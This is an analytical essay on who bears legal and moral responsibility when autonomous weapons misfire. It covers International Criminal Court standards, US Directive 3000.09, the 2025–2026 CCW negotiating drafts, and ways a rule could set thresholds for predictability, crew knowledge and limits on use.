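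At the hospital, the weapon was reliable and the crew may have understood it perfectly, but they could not predict its effects. The enemy may share the blame, particularly if it moved the radar there to shield the radar from attack. The commander's share depends on whether the radar was mobile, how close the hospital was and whether a shorter mission would have been enough. The standard of "reasonable certainty" is most useful here, because the crew could not have learned of the danger from a failure rate or an explanation of the software.

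Suppose a supervisor saw on a screen that a strike would hit a hospital and had time to cancel it, but did nothing. The supervisor's failure to act is hard to defend morally, but whether it is a crime may depend on which treaty applies. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), it seems that a person can commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a particular result. The crimes of unlawful attack under Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, while those under the Rome Statute prohibit the act of directing or launching the attack.

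The views differ most on the ferry, but an error can be foreseeable even if nobody can explain it. If tests showed that the weapon attacks a civilian radar once in a hundred missions, the commander knew about this kind of error and how likely it was, much as with the fuse. If nobody tested the weapon near ferries, the testers are at fault, because ferries are common off a coast. There is a responsibility gap only if competent people tested the weapon thoroughly and still had no reason to expect such an error. This could happen, but there are far fewer such cases than errors nobody can explain. If the army keeps using the weapon near ferries after the strike without finding the cause or measuring the risk, it cannot call the next such attack unforeseeable.

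On the facts given, the International Criminal Court would probably not convict the crew in any of the four versions, because the crew neither wanted civilians to die nor was virtually certain that they would. Those who withheld the snow results might be reckless, but they too would avoid conviction under the court's current standard, unless they knew that civilians would almost certainly die as a result.

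Bo warns of the opposite danger, that courts will blame the nearest operator. In some aviation accidents, people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. As of May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so it was unclear whether courts would make the same mistake. In the snow case, a court that considered only who pressed the button would focus on the people who knew the least.

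### Which property each kind of responsibility needs

These cases show why a 2% error rate can be enough for one kind of responsibility but not for another. The table assumes that the user knows the rate and that it holds where they use the weapon.

| Kind of responsibility | Property it mainly depends on | Is a known 2% error rate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to judge an attack beforehand | Predictability of effects, and enough understandability to notice when a known limit applies | No; the user must also know what an error could hit |
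| Moral blame for taking a risk | Reliability, technical predictability and predictability of effects, at least for the kind of harm | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and unjustified in that place |
| Responsibility accepted through the moral gambit | Understandability | It helps a person decide whether to accept, but they must also understand the system's other risks |
| Criminal responsibility for harm the user wants | None in particular, on most scholars' reading | Yes, if the user means to cause the harm |
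| Criminal responsibility at the International Criminal Court for harm the user does not want | Predictability of effects, to the point of virtual certainty | No |
| Criminal recklessness, where a court accepts it | Predictability of effects, enough for the user to recognise an unjustified risk | Possibly |
| State responsibility | No single property; for precautions, mainly predictability of effects | Possibly, if the state failed to take feasible precautions |

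Operational predictability, which concerns the weapon's individual actions, is missing from the middle column. A user may sometimes need it, for example to know whether a weapon will fly over a school, but only because it helps the user foresee the effects. The ICRC's argument about intent comes closest to treating it as necessary in itself, but it requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between intent and consequences, which need not mean foreseeing each strike.

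## Can a rule set a threshold for any of these properties?

Most kinds of responsibility for an attack depend at least partly on how well the user can predict its effects. A rule could therefore ban any weapon, or any use of one, that falls below a set level of predictability. The rule would have to specify that level, and someone would have to be able to check whether a weapon or its use meets it.

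Weapons law already contains a few thresholds of this kind. Under the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testers can check both figures by laying a few thousand mines on a range and counting how many remain and how many still work. This is practical because mines are cheap and their timers run in much the same way whoever is nearby. Targeting software is harder to test because its performance depends on the weapon's surroundings.

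### Three things nobody has agreed how to measure

In the UNIDIR study that separated the kinds of predictability, Holland Michel doubts that a rule can set thresholds for predictability or understandability. Both depend on how complex an operation is, how much the people involved can understand and what type of adversary they face. There is no agreed way to measure any of these.

Suppose a rule requires at least 95% of a weapon's attacks to strike military objects. The imaginary classifier would pass where half of the objects were military and fail badly where only 1% were, so the rule has to specify the kind of place. Testers can count vehicles per square kilometre, but one town may be much harder for the classifier than another with the same traffic if its militiamen drive the same pickup trucks as its farmers. No accepted scale combines traffic, weather, clutter and the resemblance between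 military and civilian objects into one number.

A person's capacity to understand is no easier to measure. A written test can show that an operator knows about the fog problem, but not that the operator will think of it at night with three alarms sounding. Asking people whether they understand is an even worse measure, as Baer and colleagues found with their coloured overlays.

Testers can measure how well a weapon resists the decoys they have, but an enemy will build others. If a treaty listed the decoys a weapon must resist, every army would also know which ones were not worth building.

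The objection is less damaging to rules that contain no number. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a figure, and a court can convict a driver of careless driving without a numerical measure of care. But courts have given careless driving a fairly definite meaning over thousands of cases. They have no comparable body of cases on autonomous weapons, and a state deciding whether it may legally buy one cannot wait for a judgment.

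### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, mostly sets standards without numbers. It took effect in January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. The table lists its main requirements and the properties they address.

| Requirement | Property | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The system functions "as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt | Technical predictability | "Sufficient confidence" |
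| Designers minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Reliability | "Acceptable levels" |
| Testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Operational predictability | Not specified |
| The system finishes its attacks within a certain time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Predictability of effects, through parameters of use | Whatever fits the commander's and operator's intentions |
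| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Predictability of effects | Whatever fits the commander's and operator's intentions |
| Relevant personnel can explain the technology and data sources | Explainability | "Appropriate" |
| Trained operators can understand the interface | Understandability of the controls | "Readily" |
| Operators and commanders understand the system's functioning, capabilities and limitations | Understandability | Not specified |

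The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It gives no figures because it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A weapon for use over a town should therefore face a stricter standard than one for the open sea, and no single figure would suit both.

In the directive, "failure" covers any inability to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, a decoy or "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". By this definition, the Patriot failed when it shot down the Tornado, even though its classification software worked as designed. The requirement to minimise failures is therefore much broader than an ordinary reliability requirement, and much harder to test, because testers cannot stage situations they have not anticipated.

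In practice, officials judge whether a weapon is good enough. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category or the deputy secretary waives the review because of urgent military need. One exempt category is supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify, although it would still have to be tested. The directive does not apply to mines.

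Under the directive, a weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A move to the foggy coast would therefore require new approval, if someone recognised that fog mattered. Testers must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Both requirements are sensible, but they are in tension because each update makes earlier test results less informative. The directive calls for further tests after changes, but commanders in a long war would have strong reasons to shorten them.

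Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it is unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. That phrase and other parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply, because President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to Hegseth that June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that two days before the letter, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

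### The CCW draft of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had until 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists several versions, including those from November 2024 and May 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, does not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable".

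Instead, it prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This sets a threshold for the predictability of effects, which depends on the circumstances of use. A weapon controlled by an opaque network could meet the threshold on an empty range, while a mine on a footpath might fail it. But the words "as required by IHL" make the ban only as strict as existing law, so a government that thinks existing law requires little would not have to change much.

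Under a later paragraph, "those responsible for their use" should be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects, partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It would therefore not be enough for the army's testers to know about the fog if Model C's crew and commanders did not.

Other provisions address understandability. States should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing and training for commanders and operators. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". As in the US directive, this requirement covers the controls, which can be clear even if nobody knows how the weapon recognises a target.

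Under the draft, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A weapon could apparently keep learning what a tank looks like during a mission, as long as its area, time limit and list of targets stayed the same. The draft's bans use the word "prohibited", but most of the detailed measures, including those on testing and on limits of area and time, use "should".

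### The words that left and came back

Earlier agreed language was closer to the familiar demand for predictable and reliable weapons. In January 2026 the chair presented the December draft to observers, including campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some of them wanted the language on predictability, traceability and reliability restored, and that one delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. Some also objected to the word "significantly". The chair had described some of his changes as streamlining to avoid duplication, but Acheson does not record a specific reason for dropping the three terms.

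A rule could arguably leave these properties out. If users can anticipate and limit the effects of every attack, separately requiring a predictable machine may add little. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, disagreed in March, arguing that an adequate understanding of a system's effects also depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. This is convincing for technical predictability, but less so for explainability, since people can foresee the effects of many things they cannot explain.

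The draft report of July 2026 restored the words in a paragraph that, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC urges states to keep that paragraph, but objects that the July draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. That limit would exclude a bus, which may be a military objective while it carries soldiers but is not one by nature. The ICRC traces the limit to the drafts of May and December 2025, although the December draft has the looser phrase "military objects".

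The ICRC proposed restoring the limit and adding a ban on weapons that target people, arguing that the text would otherwise do little more than restate existing law. The ICRC does not identify the states that opposed the limit. The draft had shifted from requirements that are easy to check toward ones that are hard to check. A commander can look up whether a warship is on the list of permitted targets, but someone has to decide how much predictability is "adequate".

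The chair circulated another revision on 3 September, according to the document list of the UN disarmament office, UNODA. He later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it.

The states had not agreed on what the text required. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye's delegate accepted it on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. The delegate also did not want the text read as requiring states to share source code or training data, or used as the basis for a binding treaty.

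The chair explained on the same day how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition covers a weapon if the attackers specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to strike. It does not cover a weapon used against a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves. The US directive draws a similar line, but it also treats some homing missiles as only semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. Nobody has to state how high this probability is, so an unmeasured prediction can determine which rules apply to a weapon.

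### The outcome of November 2026

The ICRC wanted the CCW's Review Conference in November to approve starting negotiations in 2027 on a binding treaty, based on the experts' text. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on that basis, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Jurist reported that during the conference the group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

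The conference instead approved two more years of expert work without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC repeated its call for binding rules, while Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on weapons that target people.

A threshold has to be more precise in a binding text than in a voluntary one. Under a voluntary text, each government can decide what "adequately predictable" means, but under a binding one, a state will eventually accuse another of a breach, and both will need some shared idea of what counts as proof. Road law has dealt with a similar problem by combining brake tests, driving tests and speed limits, and the drafters could combine tests and limits in a similar way.

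### Requiring a level of performance

A rule could set a threshold for the weapon itself, as a brake test does for a car. The threshold could be a maximum failure rate, or a minimum share of attacks that strike military objects, in each kind of environment. The main advantage is that testers can reject a bad weapon before it hurts anyone.

Even technical predictability could have a threshold of this sort. A rule could require testers to try the weapon at a site its developers had never seen, and limit how far its score may fall there. In the study by Lekhak and colleagues, two landmine detectors scored almost the same in Italy, but in the United States one detector's score fell by 9% and the other's by 73%. A limit of 20% would have passed the first and failed the second. Such a rule would need two sites that differ in ways that matter, but not a general scale of complexity.

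A weapon that works acceptably at one new site may still fail at the next. To show that the rule works, researchers would need to find that the drop in performance at the second site predicts the drop at a third, including when a team playing the enemy tries hard to deceive the weapon.

Field records would provide another check. A weapon that just meets a 1% limit should fail about ten times in 1,000 launches. If failures were independent, the chance of it failing 30 or more times would be less than one in a million. A record of 30 failures would therefore show that the test result did not apply to the conditions of those launches. But armies would have to count their failures honestly and share the records with outsiders, and Türkiye's reservation about source code and training data suggests that some governments would resist.

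### Requiring the user to know

US military departments must certify that operators have had training in a system's capabilities, and the December draft also relies on training and instructions. Such rules can easily become a check on attendance alone. Before 2003 the US Army could have certified that every Patriot operator had completed the course, even though the course left out the classification errors that testers had already found.

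A stricter rule could test the crew's forecasts. Before each launch in a simulated series, the crew would state how likely the weapon was to fail, and examiners would calculate the crew's Brier score. On the foggy coast, where Model A fails in 20% of launches, a crew that knows only this average scores 0.16. The rule might require the crew to at least halve that score, to 0.08 or lower. This avoids part of Holland Michel's objection, because the examiners would measure what the crew can foresee in particular situations rather than its general capacity to understand.

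The test works less well when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, a hundred simulated launches would include only about two failures, too few to distinguish a knowledgeable crew from a lucky one. Examiners would have to add failures, and crews might learn to expect them more often in exercises than on missions. A crew that forecasts well in a classroom may also forecast badly under fire.

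To test whether better knowledge helps, an army could randomly assign crews to the usual course or to one about the weapon's known faults, then give them all the same realistic exercises. The new course works if its graduates cancel more of the launches that would have gone wrong, without cancelling many more of the others. Examiners have to count both kinds of cancellation, because a crew could avoid every wrongful attack by cancelling every launch.

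### Limiting the use

Limits on a weapon's area, running time and number of strikes apply regardless of how well the weapon works, much as a speed limit applies regardless of how good the car or driver is. A weapon that carries four munitions can make at most four wrongful strikes, no matter how bad its software is or how clever the enemy is, and no software test could guarantee that maximum. If the weapon keeps a log, investigators can also establish afterwards whether it stayed within its limits, such as one square kilometre and half an hour.

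This makes such limits the most promising basis for a treaty, because states have to judge each other's conduct without seeing each other's test results. The other two designs work better as an army's internal rules, because an army has its own test data and can examine its own crews.

So far the texts make little use of this advantage. The December draft lists suitable kinds of limit but gives no number of hours, kilometres or strikes. The US directive requires the time and area to match the intentions of the commander and operator, so a commander who intended to search a whole province for a week could comply. The drafters have some reason to hesitate over numbers, since an hour may be harmless at sea but far too long in a market. They could set separate limits for towns, open country and the sea. These categories are crude, but commanders would usually agree on which one applied.

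Limits on target types still depend on the weapon's reliability. A rule that allows attacks only on tanks protects tractors only if the weapon can tell them apart. The ICRC's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people is easier to check when a programmer has written the profile as a list of instructions. If the software learned the profile from data, inspectors might need to see that data.

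An army can also evade a limit on each weapon by launching more weapons, as in the example of the forty small missions. To find out whether limits work, researchers would therefore have to compare wrongful strikes per target destroyed, not only per launch, before and after an army tightened the limits. They would also have to check whether commanders had switched to cruder weapons. The Patriots of 2003 killed three allied airmen even though they already operated under some restrictions of this kind, since they were defending fixed areas against missiles and their operators supervised them.
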